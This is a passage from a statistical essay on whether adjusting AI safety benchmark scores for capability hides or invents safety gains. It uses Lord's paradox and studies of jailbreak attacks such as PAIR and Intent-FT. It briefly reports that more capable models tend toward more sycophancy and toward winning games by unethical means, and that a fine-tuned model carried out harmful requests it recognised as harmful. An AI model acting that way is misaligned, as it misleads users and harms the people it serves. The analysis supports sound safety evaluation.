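Product terms can be misread in a similar way. In the earlier example with S = 2·T + 3·C + T·C, the method's direct gain grew with capability. The last term also means that a point of capability adds one more point of safety in a model that has had the method than in one that hasn't. Westreich and Greenland show that a hidden cause can produce such a pattern. If the method works better in models that had more effort put into them, and those models also tend to be more capable, the regression will show the method working better at higher capability, even though making a particular model more capable would not make the method work better.

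### Mediator, confounder or cause

Arnold and colleagues consider whether chemotherapy raises the risk of blood clots. In their diagram, tumour size influences both the choice of treatment and the risk of clots, so an analyst should hold it fixed. The analyst should leave out the platelet count, because chemotherapy changes it and it in turn affects clotting. An analyst who instead wants to know how the platelet count affects the risk has to hold chemotherapy fixed, because chemotherapy affects both. The two questions need different regressions even though the diagram is the same.

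Capability changes roles in the same way. When the question is what a method does to safety, and the method makes models more capable, capability is a mediator:

method → capability → safety, with a further arrow from method to safety

If developers assign the method at random, the analyst regresses safety on the method alone, which gives 8 in the running example.

Now suppose that the method does not change capability, but that developers give it mostly to later and larger models. Capability is then a confounder:

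method ← capability → safety, with a further arrow from method to safety

Suppose the models that get the method were already 2 points more capable than the others. The method adds 2 points of safety, and each point of capability adds 3. The models with the method then score 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 points higher on safety, and a regression that includes capability gives a coefficient of 2 for the method. The version of the running example without hidden effort produced the same two figures, but the method's total effect was 8 in that version and is 2 here. The two cases cannot be distinguished from the scores alone.

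The question may also be what scaling does, that is, how much safer a model becomes when its developer makes it larger and more capable. Capability is then the cause itself. In the running example, the method and effort are common causes of capability and safety:

capability ← method → safety

capability ← effort → safety

with an arrow from capability to safety as well. The analyst has to hold both the method and effort fixed, which gives 3. If nobody has recorded effort, a better comparison is between models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same data and the same procedure, since much of the effort behind them is the same.

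For this question, safety work can itself become a mediator. Some developers may do more safety work on a model because it is more capable:

capability → safety work → safety

If developers do more safety work as they scale up, holding that work fixed removes part of scaling's effect on safety. An analyst may still want to hold it fixed to estimate how larger models would behave without the extra work. But this estimates only the direct effect of capability, so it can't be used to forecast how safe the larger models will be at release.

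### Do later models simply get more safety work?

Ren and colleagues treat a high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability as a sign that the benchmark probably measures capability. As a further check, they correlated safety scores with the computation used in training, which they could find or estimate for 21 of their 26 chat models. For MT-Bench, which tests for answers that people prefer, that correlation was 79.8%, about the same as its correlation with capability.

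adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, presented these results on LessWrong, an online forum, where a commenter objected to this reading. More capable models also tend to be newer, and developers of newer models can draw on more safety research. Capable models may therefore score well because they have had more safety interventions, in which case the correlation describes the recent history of AI development more than it describes the benchmark. The commenter added that the correlation could change if developers began to remove knowledge useful for weapons from new models, and that someone could lower it by choosing which models to include. The correlation with training computation does not answer the objection, because newer models usually take more computation to train as well.

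One of the researchers agreed that the correlations do not establish causation and that they depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks. He saw them as a starting point for finding out which safety problems will persist as models scale, and thought the method made most sense for models trained with similar techniques, or even from one family. That restriction would remove many of the differences in safety work that the commenter had in mind. Without the restriction, the correlation can help forecast safety scores if developers carry on as before, but it cannot separate the effect of scaling from the effect of the safety work that accompanied it.

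The objection can support a capability control or count against it. Let W be the amount of safety work on a model, measured like capability in standard deviations from the average. Both grow with release date, and they correlate at 0.8. Consider two possible worlds:

World A: S = 4·W

World B: S = 3.2·C + noise with a variance of 5.76

In both worlds, safety correlates with capability at 0.8, and regressing safety on capability gives a slope of 3.2. But capability has no effect on safety in world A, and safety work has no effect on it in world B.

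In world B, the objection is a reason to adjust. Models with one more unit of safety work score 2.56 points higher on average, but only because they are more capable. A regression on both safety work and capability correctly estimates an effect of 0 for safety work, as does a residualized score.

In world A, the residualized score understates the effect of safety work. Each unit of safety work adds 4 points, but residualizing multiplies this by the factor 1 − r² derived earlier, here 0.36, which leaves 1.44. The covariate regression still gives 4 for safety work and 0 for capability, but it needs a record of W. Ren and colleagues' correlation uses only S and C, so it is the same in both worlds.

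An analyst usually knows whether developers used a particular method on a model, but knows much less about their other safety work. If the method also raises capability, this unrecorded work acts much like the hidden effort in the running example, where adjusting for capability turned a gain of 8 into −4. If developers used the method mainly on newer models, that is a reason to compare models from about the same date. Matching on capability is a weaker remedy, because a small recent model and a large older one can have the same capability score but very different amounts of safety work behind them. Matching on date is also imperfect, since developers who release models in the same month may differ greatly in how much safety work they do.

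## Lord's paradox: two careful analyses that disagree

In 1967 Frederic Lord, who worked on the statistics of educational testing, published a two-page note on a puzzle that statisticians have argued about ever since. Two competent people analyse the same data and disagree over whether to adjust for an earlier difference between groups. An analyst who compares the safety of two developers' models faces much the same choice, although part of the puzzle does not carry over.

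### The dining hall

A university wants to know how the food in its dining halls affects students' weight, and whether the effect differs by sex. Staff weigh each student in September and again in June. Lord plotted the results without giving numbers, so suppose that boys average 70 kg and girls 55 kg in both months. Individual students gain or lose weight during the year, but within each sex the distribution of weights is the same in June as in September.

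One statistician compares gain scores, which are June weight minus September weight. The average gain is 0 for both boys and girls, so he sees no evidence that the diet affects either sex or affects them differently.

A colleague uses analysis of covariance. He regresses June weight on sex and September weight, just as a capability control regresses safety on the method and capability. Within each sex, a student who weighs 1 kg more than another in September weighs 0.6 kg more in June on average, so the fitted lines are

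boys: June = 28 + 0.6·September

girls: June = 22 + 0.6·September

The lines are 6 kg apart at every September weight. If a boy and a girl both weigh 60 kg in September, the boy's expected weight in June is 64 kg and the girl's is 58 kg. The colleague concludes that boys gain more, on average, than girls who start at the same weight.

The slope is less than 1 because of regression to the mean. Students who are unusually heavy or light for their sex in September tend to be closer to their sex's average by June. A 60 kg boy is light for a boy and tends to gain weight, while a 60 kg girl is heavy for a girl and tends to lose weight.

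Both calculations are correct. The expected gain at a September weight of w is 28 − 0.4·w for a boy and 22 − 0.4·w for a girl, so at equal weights the boy is expected to gain 6 kg more. But boys start the year 15 kg heavier on average, and each extra kilogram in September lowers the expected gain by 0.4 kg. Their extra weight therefore lowers their average gain by 6 kg, which exactly cancels the difference at equal weights.

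*Lord's Paradox Revisited* (Pearl, 2016) explains why the result still seems wrong to most people. People expect a difference that holds in every subgroup to hold in the whole population. This is true of causal effects as long as the subgroups stay the same size, but boys and girls are distributed differently across the weight classes.

Lord concluded that, with the data such studies usually have, no procedure can reliably allow for preexisting differences. Others think he was making a narrower point. Shiffrin argues in *The Chasm between Scientific and Statistical Inference Demonstrated by Lord's Paradox* that Lord wanted to show how absurd it is to use analysis of covariance without a good reason, and that the word "paradox" in his title misled readers into thinking the analysis might have been valid.

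### Holland and Rubin: the missing comparison

Lord's university asked about the effect of its diet, but all its students ate that diet. Holland and Rubin argue in *On Lord's Paradox* that both statisticians describe the data correctly, but that neither description is a causal conclusion. The diet's effect on a student is the difference between the student's June weight and what that weight would have been on some other diet. Nobody observed the weight on another diet, so to draw a causal conclusion each statistician has to make an assumption about it that cannot be checked against the data.

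It is easy to see how much depends on this. Suppose that on another diet every student's June weight would have been m + k·September on average, with the same m and k for both sexes. Then the diet's average effect is 70 − (m + 70·k) for boys and 55 − (m + 55·k) for girls. The difference between these effects is

15 − 15·k = 15·(1 − k)

If students would otherwise have kept their September weight, then k = 1 and m = 0, and the diet has no effect on either sex. If k = 0.6, the diet adds 6 kg more to boys than to girls, whatever the value of m. If k = 1.2, it adds 3 kg less. The measurements fit all three assumptions because they include no students on another diet.

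The dispute would mostly disappear if there were a control group and students were assigned to diets at random. Senn (2019) points out in *Red herrings and the art of cause fishing* that the two methods would then have the same expected result, because the groups would start with the same average weight apart from chance.

### Pearl: September weight as a mediator

Pearl sets the diet aside, because it is the same for everyone, and asks how sex affects weight gain. Sex influences September weight, which in turn influences June weight:

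sex → September weight → June weight, with a further arrow from sex to June weight

September weight is therefore a mediator. The gain-score statistician estimates the total effect of sex on the gain, and the covariance statistician estimates the direct effect. In Pearl's linear version of the diagram, a is the effect of sex on September weight, b is its direct effect on June weight, and c is the effect of September weight on June weight. The total effect of sex on the gain is then b − a·(1 − c). With a = 15, b = 6 and c = 0.6, the total effect is 6 − 15 × 0.4 = 0 and the direct effect is 6. Pearl thinks both statisticians are right and Lord gave up too soon.

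Holland and Rubin did not read the problem this way because their principle of "no causation without manipulation" excludes causes that nobody can change. Pearl suggests that readers who share this worry think of sex hormones as the cause instead.

In 2007 the statisticians Wainer and Brown made the cause something people can change. They replaced the two sexes with two dining rooms that serve different food, and heavier students tend to choose one of the rooms. The numbers can stay as they are, with averages of 70 kg in one room and 55 kg in the other, but September weight is now a confounder:

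room ← September weight → June weight, with a further arrow from room to June weight

Pearl concludes that the room's effect is 6 kg. He says the covariance statistician is right and the gain-score statistician is "flatly wrong". Wainer and Brown had concluded that each statistician was right under his own untestable assumption, but Pearl replies that no assumption would justify the gain-score conclusion.

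This goes too far. Suppose a student's long-term build determines both their room and their usual weight, and each month's recorded weight also includes a temporary fluctuation. Suppose too that build accounts for 60% of the variance in September weight within each room, and the food makes no difference. The slope within each room is then 0.6, average weights stay at 70 and 55 kg, and the regression gives a false effect of 6 kg. Adjusting for September weight removes only part of the difference in build, because September weight is an imperfect record of it. The gain score removes the effect of build completely and correctly gives 0. Pearl assumes there are no hidden common causes, and build is one. But he expects both methods to fail when such causes exist, and here the gain score succeeds.

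Senn accepts the covariance answer only if the slope within rooms also applies between rooms, which the data cannot test. The slope of 0.6 comes from comparing students who eat in the same room, but the adjustment uses it to account for a 15 kg difference between rooms. If weight differences persist more strongly between rooms than within them, 0.6 is too low. This happens in the long-term build example, where the difference between rooms persists in full. Senn also faults the standard error from the covariance analysis.

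*Addendum on Lord's Paradox*, a 2026 blog post, also gives a causal explanation, but uses a different diagram from Pearl's.

### Tennant and colleagues: the trouble with change scores

Tennant, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data*, compare the gain score and the adjusted regression with a third analysis, a plain comparison of the final measurements. For Lord's students, comparing final weights gives a difference of 70 − 55 = 15 kg. On Pearl's diagram this is the total effect of sex on June weight, of which 6 kg is direct and 0.6 × 15 = 9 kg comes through September weight. Adjusting for September weight therefore leaves out the 9 kg, which is most of the effect.

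They checked this by simulating how waist size affects insulin levels, with figures based on a survey of American adults. In one scenario, waist size had already affected the first insulin measurement, so that measurement was a mediator. The plain comparison gave the total effect they had set, 0.200, and the adjusted regression gave the direct effect, 0.050, but the change score gave −0.031, which has the wrong sign for either effect. In another scenario, the first insulin level affected waist size and was therefore a confounder. The adjusted regression gave the correct 0.200, and the change score gave 0.119. All three methods agreed only when waist size was unrelated to the first insulin measurement and no hidden variable affected them both, as in a randomised experiment.

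In the 2026 revision of *Lord's 'paradox' explained* (2023), Tennant, Tomova and colleagues reject the idea that Lord's statisticians are simply answering different questions. They treat both methods as attempts to estimate the effect of sex on June weight at a fixed September weight, and say that the methods usually err in opposite directions. The change score subtracts all of the September difference, although only part of it carries over to June. In the example it subtracts 15 kg instead of 9, and the extra 6 kg cancels the direct effect.

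The adjusted regression can also get the direct effect wrong, either because September weight is measured with error or because the model omits something that affects weight at both times. In the simulation, boys were 12 kg heavier than girls at both times and the direct effect was 6 kg. The change score gave 0.0 kg in every version. The regression gave 6.0 kg with exact September weights, 7.8 kg when those weights included measurement error, and 7.0 kg with the average of two such measurements. In a version where physical activity differed between the sexes and lowered weight at both times, a regression without activity gave 2.4 kg. Adding a model of activity brought the estimate back to 6.0 kg.

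Pearl agrees with Tennant and colleagues on the arithmetic and mostly on the diagram, but they disagree about whether the total effect of sex on the gain is worth estimating. That effect is a legitimate quantity, and it is 0. But the gain subtracts a September weight that sex had already influenced, so the effect can be 0 even though sex affects weight in both months. Gilthorpe and Tu (2020), responding to Nickerson and Brown, prefer to define change as the part of June weight that September weight does not explain. They conclude that none of the available analyses gives the total effect of sex on weight change.

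### Two developers

Suppose that developer A's models average 60 on capability and 80 on safety, and developer B's average 40 and 60. Among models from the same developer, one more point of capability goes with half a point more safety:

A: S = 50 + 0.5·C

B: S = 40 + 0.5·C

The raw gap in safety is 20 points. The gap after adjusting for capability is 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 10 points.

Both gaps are correct as descriptions. The raw gap of 20 is how much safer a typical model from A is than a typical model from B. The adjusted gap of 10 is how much safer A's models are than B's at the same capability level, which is useful to a customer who has already decided how capable a model must be.

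B might instead want to know how much safer its models would become if it adopted A's methods. Nobody has observed this, so the answer depends on why A's models are more capable. If A's methods made them more capable, and capability improves safety at the rate the slope suggests, B can expect to gain the full 20 points, 10 of them through capability. Capability is then a mediator, like September weight in Pearl's diagram. If A's models are more capable only because A has more computing power, which B would not get by copying A's methods, capability is a confounder and B can expect to gain 10 points.

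The adjusted figure also assumes that the slope within each developer holds between developers, the same step Senn questions for the dining rooms. Perhaps whatever makes A's models more capable as a group, such as cleaner data, adds a full point of safety for each point of capability. Capability would then account for all 20 points, and the adjusted gap should be 0. Testing more models from A and B would not settle this, because there would still be only two developers to compare. For the same reason, a standard error based on the spread of individual models can make the 10-point adjusted gap look more certain than it is.

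Noise in the capability test also biases the adjusted gap. If noise accounts for 30% of the variance in capability scores among each developer's models, the slope on true capability is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The gap between equally capable models is then 20 − 0.71 × 20, or about 5.7 points, rather than the reported 10.

The two developers may also have few models of similar capability to compare. If each developer's capability scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, only about 2% of A's models score below 50 and about 2% of B's score above it. The adjusted gap then mostly comes from extending two straight lines into ranges where one developer has hardly any models. Lord's diagram has the same weakness, because the boys' and girls' weights barely overlap. Tennant and colleagues advise limiting such a comparison to the range where the groups overlap, and changing the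 question to match.

With these figures, residualizing safety on capability shrinks the gap to 2 points, because a single line fitted to equal numbers of both developers' models has a slope of 0.9 instead of 0.5. Wang and colleagues compared developers using residualized ranks, so the differences they found could be smaller than the differences at equal capability.

### Why the gain score does not carry over

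Lord's students are weighed twice in the same units, so subtracting September weight from June weight makes sense. Capability and safety are different quantities, so the result of subtracting one from the other depends on the units. Subtracting capability from safety gives 80 − 60 = 20 for A and 60 − 40 = 20 for B, a difference of 0 that looks like the gain-score result. If capability scores were doubled, the averages would be 120 and 80, and the subtraction would give −40 for A and −20 for B, putting A 20 points behind. The adjusted gap would still be 10, because the slope would halve as the difference in capability doubled.

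| Analysis | Boys minus girls | Developer A minus developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome, unadjusted | 15 kg | 20 points |
| Outcome adjusted for the other variable | 6 kg | 10 points |
| Outcome minus the other variable | 0 kg | no meaningful figure |

Lord's 1969 follow-up note is therefore a closer match. It compares the college grades of underprivileged students, who started with lower aptitude scores, with those of a control group. Pearl notes that Lord chose two variables on different scales so that nobody would be tempted to subtract one from the other. Gilthorpe and Tu add that the choice is then whether to adjust.

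In the same note, Lord gave a reason for wanting the adjusted figure. If an agricultural treatment changes both a crop's yield and its height, a farmer who can control height by other means would find it useful to know how the treatment affects yield at a fixed height. Similarly, the adjusted gap is useful to a developer that can control capability separately and plans to.

The full paradox arises again if developers run the same safety test before and after training. Suppose A adopts a new training method and its models' average rises from 80 to 86, while B changes nothing and its average stays at 60. Suppose also that the slope of the later score on the earlier one is 0.6 within each developer. The gain-score analysis gives an effect of 6 points for the new method, and the covariance analysis gives 26 − 0.6 × 20 = 14 points.

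The gain score is right if the gap between the developers would have stayed at 20 points without the method. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. The assumption is doubtful when scores are capped at 100, because A's models have less room to improve than B's. The first test must also come before the method has had any effect, or its scores will already include some of the method's benefit, just as September weight already reflects sex. The covariance analysis is right if the earlier scores led A to adopt the method and also influenced the later scores, with no hidden common cause. Neither analysis holds capability fixed, so neither removes a safety gain simply because it came through capability.

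## Does capability make models behave more safely?

A capability control can hide a safety gain only if the gain came through capability. The running example assumes that it did, with each extra point of capability adding 3 points of safety. If the real figure were zero, the adjustment would have no such gain to remove, and if it were negative, the adjustment would hide a safety loss.

The usual case for a positive effect has a step in the middle:

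capability → understanding → safe behaviour

A more capable model may recognise that an innocent-looking request has a harmful purpose, or know a fact that makes the obvious advice dangerous, and so refuse or advise something else. In a linear causal model, the effect along this path is the product of the effects its two arrows represent. It is zero if either effect is zero, so each arrow needs its own evidence. Capability can also affect behaviour in other ways, for example by giving a model the skill to carry out a harmful task well.

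### Does understanding grow with capability?

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 messages that the researchers wrote in the voice of people who ask for help but cannot use the usual solutions. A stateless person, for example, may risk detention by going to the police. The messages never state the constraint but contain clues to it. People from the regions concerned recognised the writer's situation in 189 of the 200 messages that the researchers checked with them.

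Another language model scored the responses of 15 models on a scale from 1 to 5. Comprehension, meaning how well a response infers the hidden situation, ranged from 2.11 for LFM2-24B to 4.41 for GPT-6.1-Sol. It rose within model families, from 3.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.15 for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 3.72 for GPT-5.5 to 4.41 for GPT-6.1-Sol.

Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tested whether models understand harmful requests by asking them directly. Their benchmark has 2,902 harmful requests that someone wearing smart glasses might speak aloud, each paired with a few seconds of video from the wearer's viewpoint. They asked nine models what the user wanted to do and whether this could hurt anyone, and if so whom, how and with what result. A request counted as understood if the model named the right action and scored at least 3 out of 5 for explaining the harm.

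Qwen2.5-Omni understood 31.2% of the requests in its 3-billion-parameter version and 46.9% in its 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model identified the action less often (61.8% against 75.3%) but recognised the harm more often (69.2% against 37.4%).

Both comparisons suggest that understanding grows with capability, although models in the same family can differ in training as well as general ability. Recognising harm also depends partly on values. Muse Spark 1.2, which understood the most requests overall, understood 92.4% of those that would hurt another person in view but only 65.0% of those that would hurt the wearer. Han and colleagues suggest that models may treat a risk to the user as a personal choice. Greater general knowledge would not necessarily change that.

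### Training a model to work out what the user wants

Comparing existing models cannot isolate the effect of understanding, because the models also differ in other ways. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, instead trained models to write out the intent behind a request before answering it, a method they call Intent-FT.

They took 100 disguised harmful requests, such as ones framed as fiction, and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, state the real aim of each and write a safe reply. They added at least five times as many harmless requests, with intent statements and helpful replies, so that the trained model would state the intent of every request and remain useful.

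They then attacked the models with 100 harmful instructions. In one attack, called PAIR, a language model keeps rewriting an instruction to get past the target's defences. An attack succeeded if the judge, GPT-4.1, gave the response the highest harmfulness score. The table compares Intent-FT with two other defences. One is ordinary safety training, which adds examples of openly harmful requests with safe replies. The other is a prompt that asks an unchanged model to analyse the user's intent first.

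| Model | No defence | Ordinary safety training | Prompt to analyse intent | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 98% | 32% | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99% | 100% | 89% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98% | 96% | 60% | 40% |

Another attack, which adapts its prompt to the target over many attempts, still succeeded 49% of the time against the trained Qwen model, down from 99%.

A model that refused everything would also resist these attacks. Yeo and colleagues therefore tested the models on 250 harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "smash" an exam. Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refused fewer of these requests after Intent-FT than they did with no defence, while ordinary safety training made refusals much more common. The two models gave fewer harmful answers and also refused fewer harmless requests, which suggests that they got better at telling the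 two kinds of request apart.

In another test, Yeo and colleagues changed only the information available to a model. They took attack prompts that had succeeded completely against the original models and added the intent statements that the trained models had written. With these statements, the original GPT-4.1-mini resisted nearly all of the attacks and Llama resisted many more than before, but Qwen improved only a little. Yeo and colleagues think Qwen improved less because its original safety training was weaker. If so, understanding a prompt's intent makes a model safer only to the extent that the model already tends to refuse what it recognises as harmful.

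This is the best evidence here that understanding affects behaviour, but it does not fully isolate its effect. The training examples paired each disguised request with a safe reply, so they may have taught refusal as well as recognition. When Yeo and colleagues trained Llama only on the harmless requests and their intent statements, it still gave many harmful answers. About 60 disguised harmful requests were enough for a robust defence. Ordinary safety training was an imperfect control because it lacked both the intent statements and the disguised requests. A better control would use the same disguised requests and safe replies without the intent statements.

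Intent-FT improved understanding without consistently improving general capability. The trained models' scores on three reasoning tests changed by between −4.8 and +1.9 points, so adjusting for general capability would remove almost none of the safety gain. The invented training procedure in the running example improves understanding but also raises capability by 10 points. The critique applies to Intent-FT only if the capability score includes a test of how well models work out intent.

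*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that changing a model's internal estimate of whether its user means harm changes how often it refuses the same request.

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli et al., 2023) found that models could avoid some kinds of harmful output when told to, but only from about 22 billion parameters upwards. This ability typically improved with size and with training on human feedback. The researchers thought that models of that size had learned to follow instructions and to apply concepts such as stereotyping. The study does not show that scale alone makes models safer, because the models also needed an instruction and the right training.

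### Recognising the harm and complying anyway

Han and colleagues also recorded whether each model refused the requests, counting any response that withheld harmful help as a refusal. Pooled over the nine models, the refusal rate was 50.2% for requests whose harm the models could identify and 24.4% for the rest. The table shows refusal rates for five of the models, calculated from the researchers' figures.

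| Model | Requests understood | Refused when understood | Refused when not understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 1.5 | 19.9% | 36% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 46.9% | 30% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47.7% | 63% | 30% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 70.7% | 50% | 25% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.8% | 88% | 65% |

The pooled gap of 26 points overstates the effect of understanding on refusal. Muse Spark understood the most requests and also refused the most, even among those it did not understand, so it raises the pooled refusal rate for understood requests. The gap within a single model averages 16 points across the nine models, ranging from 2 for Baichuan to 33 for Gemma. Even 16 points may overstate the effect, because an openly harmful request is easier both to understand and to refuse.

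The same figures show how little of the difference between two models may come from understanding. Muse Spark refused 84% of all requests and Gemini-3-Flash refused 42%. If Gemini had understood as many requests as Muse Spark but refused at its own rates, it would have refused

0.828 × 49.6% + 0.172 × 24.6% ≈ 45%

Better understanding would therefore account for about 3 of the 42 points between them. The rest comes from how readily each model refuses, which depends heavily on the developer's training. The result is similar for the two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, where the larger model refused 23.4% of requests and the smaller 13.4%. Better understanding accounts for about 2 of those 10 points. These calculations assume that a model would refuse newly understood requests as often as the ones it already understood.

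Han and colleagues asked about harm in separate questions, which may overstate what a model notices while it is answering. A model can name a danger when asked about it but miss the same danger when asked only for help. *XL-SafetyBench* made a similar comparison by giving ten frontier models short messages in which a user unknowingly planned to break a local taboo, and longer tasks in which the same taboos appeared as minor details. One example was giving chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where they signify death. The models pointed out the problem in 83.2% of the short messages but only 49.9% of the longer tasks, and all ten did worse on the longer tasks.

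Intent-FT may work partly by closing this gap. If a model has to state the intent before it answers, it is more likely to use what it already understands. This would also explain why behaviour changed so much while scores on general reasoning tests stayed about the same.

A model that recognises a request as harmful may still comply. Yeo and colleagues simulated an attacker who retrains a model on 100 harmful instructions with compliant answers. Afterwards, Llama could correctly state that a request was harmful and then carry it out. Attacks on the retrained model succeeded 62% of the time with the prompt to analyse intent, compared with 71% without any defence.

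### More capable models from the same developer

Comparing models from one family removes some of the differences in safety work between developers. Iranmanesh and colleagues scored how safe each response would be to follow, averaging physical and social harm, with higher scores meaning safer. They also scored whether the user could carry out the advice. They call this second score "capability", but the table lists it as feasibility because it is much narrower than C, the general capability score.

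| Change of model | Comprehension | Feasibility | Safety of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.28 | +0.71 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.11 | +0.61 | +0.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.02 | +0.58 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1-Sol | +0.69 | +1.42 | +0.49 |

In the Claude and Gemini families, the advice became much more practical but hardly any safer. This counts against the idea that a better model automatically gives safer advice. It is weaker evidence about whether better comprehension makes advice safer, because comprehension barely changed between the Gemini models. In the GPT family, where comprehension rose most, safety also rose by about half a point. The gain was larger for physical harm (0.75) than for social harm, such as punishment by the user's family or employer (0.23).

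The family comparisons also cover only the upper part of the range. Across all 15 models, the published averages for comprehension and safety of advice correlate at about 0.96, but the correlation falls to about 0.8 without the four weakest models. Kimi-K2.6's safety score was 3.06, almost the same as GPT-6.1-Sol's 3.08, although Kimi-K2.6's comprehension score was 0.38 lower. A model that misses the situation entirely gives dangerous advice, but once a model understands it fairly well, further understanding seems to help less. The same judge gave both scores, so its errors could account for some of the correlation.

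*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how often models choose harmful tools when a task puts them under pressure. This tendency correlated with capability at only about 0.10, which could mean that capability has no effect on such choices or that it has opposing effects that roughly cancel.

### Language ability and resistance to attacks

*XL-SafetyBench* reports that the correlation between a model's accuracy in a language and the success rate of attacks weakened from −0.47 to −0.03 once model and language averages were removed. This adjustment in effect compares each model with itself across languages.

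If knowing a language better helped a model recognise harmful requests in it, and recognising them led it to refuse, attacks should succeed less often in the languages the model handles unusually well. The adjusted correlation shows no sign of this.

But the adjustment also removes any safety benefit that general capability gives a model in every language. On average, attacks succeed 2.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 98.8% of the time against Mistral Large 3. Differences in safety training probably explain most of a gap this large between two frontier models, but the adjusted correlation cannot confirm this because it excludes the gap.

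The estimate is also imprecise. With ten models and ten languages, removing the averages leaves 9 × 9 = 81 independent pieces of information. Even if the remaining variation behaves like a random sample, a correlation of −0.03 is compatible with true values from about −0.25 to +0.19. Noise in the measure of language ability also pulls the correlation toward zero. At 85% accuracy, a 500-question test has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If a model's real variation across languages is about that size once the averages are removed, this noise alone would shrink a true correlation of −0.30 to about −0.21.

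### When capability makes behaviour worse

A weak model may be harmless because it does not understand what a user wants. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when a model combines several images. Across a broad range of models, those that understood more also tended to comply with more harmful requests, and many of the weaker models' harmless answers came from misunderstanding. The most capable closed models were exceptions, as they reasoned well but complied with comparatively few harmful requests. The study compares existing models, so it does not establish that better reasoning caused the extra compliance.

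XL-SafetyBench also includes 27 models built for particular countries, and some seem to be harmless for the same reason. Attacks on CroissantLLM, a French-English model, succeeded only 8.0% of the time, but it scored near chance on a test of general knowledge. Of the seven models with attack success rates below 35%, four gave irrelevant or incoherent answers more often than they refused. The researchers call this "comprehension-masked safety". If a developer improved such a model's comprehension without improving its refusals, people would receive harmful help that the old model could not give.

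A simple calculation shows how capability can first lower safety and then raise it. Let p be the probability that a model can understand and carry out a harmful request, and let q be the probability that it refuses a request that it could carry out. The probability of harmful help is then

p × (1 − q)

| Capability | p | q | Probability of harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
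| 50 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

As capability rises from 40 to 50, the model can do more harm but refuses no more often. From 50 to 60, it refuses much more often, which outweighs its greater ability to do harm. Harm rises by 30 percentage points and then falls by 30, so its correlation with capability across the three models is exactly zero. A near-zero correlation like the one in PropensityBench could hide a similar pattern.

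The sign also depends on why q rises. If more capable models refuse more because they are better at recognizing the harm, capability itself improves safety at the top of the range. If they refuse more because developers do more safety work on their strongest models, capability alone would only increase p, and the improvement would come from the safety work.

Besides the −66.8% for sycophancy, Ren and colleagues found a negative correlation with capability, −49.9%, on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games in which a player can get ahead by unethical means. Greater capability could plausibly cause both declines. A model that reads people better can more easily tell which opinion a user wants to hear, and a model that plans better can find more ways to win by deception. But developers also train newer models differently, for instance by changing how much they reward answers that people like,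 so the correlations don't show how much of these declines capability causes.

If capability does make some behaviour worse, a capability control can hide a real loss of safety. Suppose that the training procedure from the running example again raises C from 50 to 60, but S is now a sycophancy test on which higher scores mean less echoing of the user's opinions. Among other models, each extra 10 points of capability goes with 6 fewer points on the test:

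S = 90 − 0.6·C

After the training, the model is better at working out what users think and more often tells them what they want to hear, so its score falls from 60 to 54. The line predicts 60 before training and 54 afterwards. The residualized score is 0 both times, so the analyst reports no change.

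## Real gain or scoring artefact: two paths with the same correlation

The earlier sections treated the safety score as if it were safe behaviour. Safe behaviour is what a model does when people use it, and we observe only a little of it. A safety score is the result of one test marked by one rule, and that rule can reward things other than safe behaviour. On R-Judge, the test that uses records of agents' actions, Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690 out of 1 on the main metric. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

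Capability can also raise a score without changing behaviour. A more capable model may know more of the facts a test gives points for, or may work out what the grader is looking for. This rise is a scoring artefact, but it produces the same correlation between capability and score as a real improvement would.

### Two worlds with the same scores

Let B stand for safe behaviour, measured as the score a perfect test would give. In the first invented example, training raised C from 50 to 60 and S from 60 to 66, and other models followed the line S = 30 + 0.6·C. Two different worlds fit these scores:

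Real gain: B = 30 + 0.6·C + e, and S = B

Artefact: B = 60 + e, and S = B + 0.6·(C − 50)

The term e covers differences between models that have nothing to do with capability. In the first world, capability makes models safer and the test records this correctly. In the second, capability does nothing for safety, but the test awards 0.6 points for each point of it. Substituting B into the equation for S gives the same result both times:

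S = 30 + 0.6·C + e

The two worlds produce the same scores for every model, and therefore the same correlation, slope and residuals. Testing more models would only measure the slope of 0.6 more precisely. After the training, B is 66 in the first world and 60 in the second, but S is 66 in both. The true gain is 6 in the first world and 0 in the second. An analyst who controls for capability reports 0 in both worlds, and one who does not reports 6 in both.

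Most real tests probably mix the two. Let g be the points of safe behaviour that each point of capability adds, and k the extra points that the test awards for capability itself. If a method adds a points of capability and d points of safety by other routes, the three quantities are:

| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Change in safe behaviour | d + a·g |
| Change in the score | d + a·(g + k) |
| Change after adjusting for capability | d |

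The raw change is wrong by a·k and the adjusted change by a·g. With a = 10, d = 0, g = 0.2 and k = 0.4, behaviour improves by 2 points, while the raw change is 6 and the adjusted change is 0. The true change lies between these two figures whenever g and k are both positive, but it can lie outside them if one is negative. With g = −0.2 and k = 0.8, the raw and adjusted changes are still 6 and 0, but behaviour worsens by 2 points.

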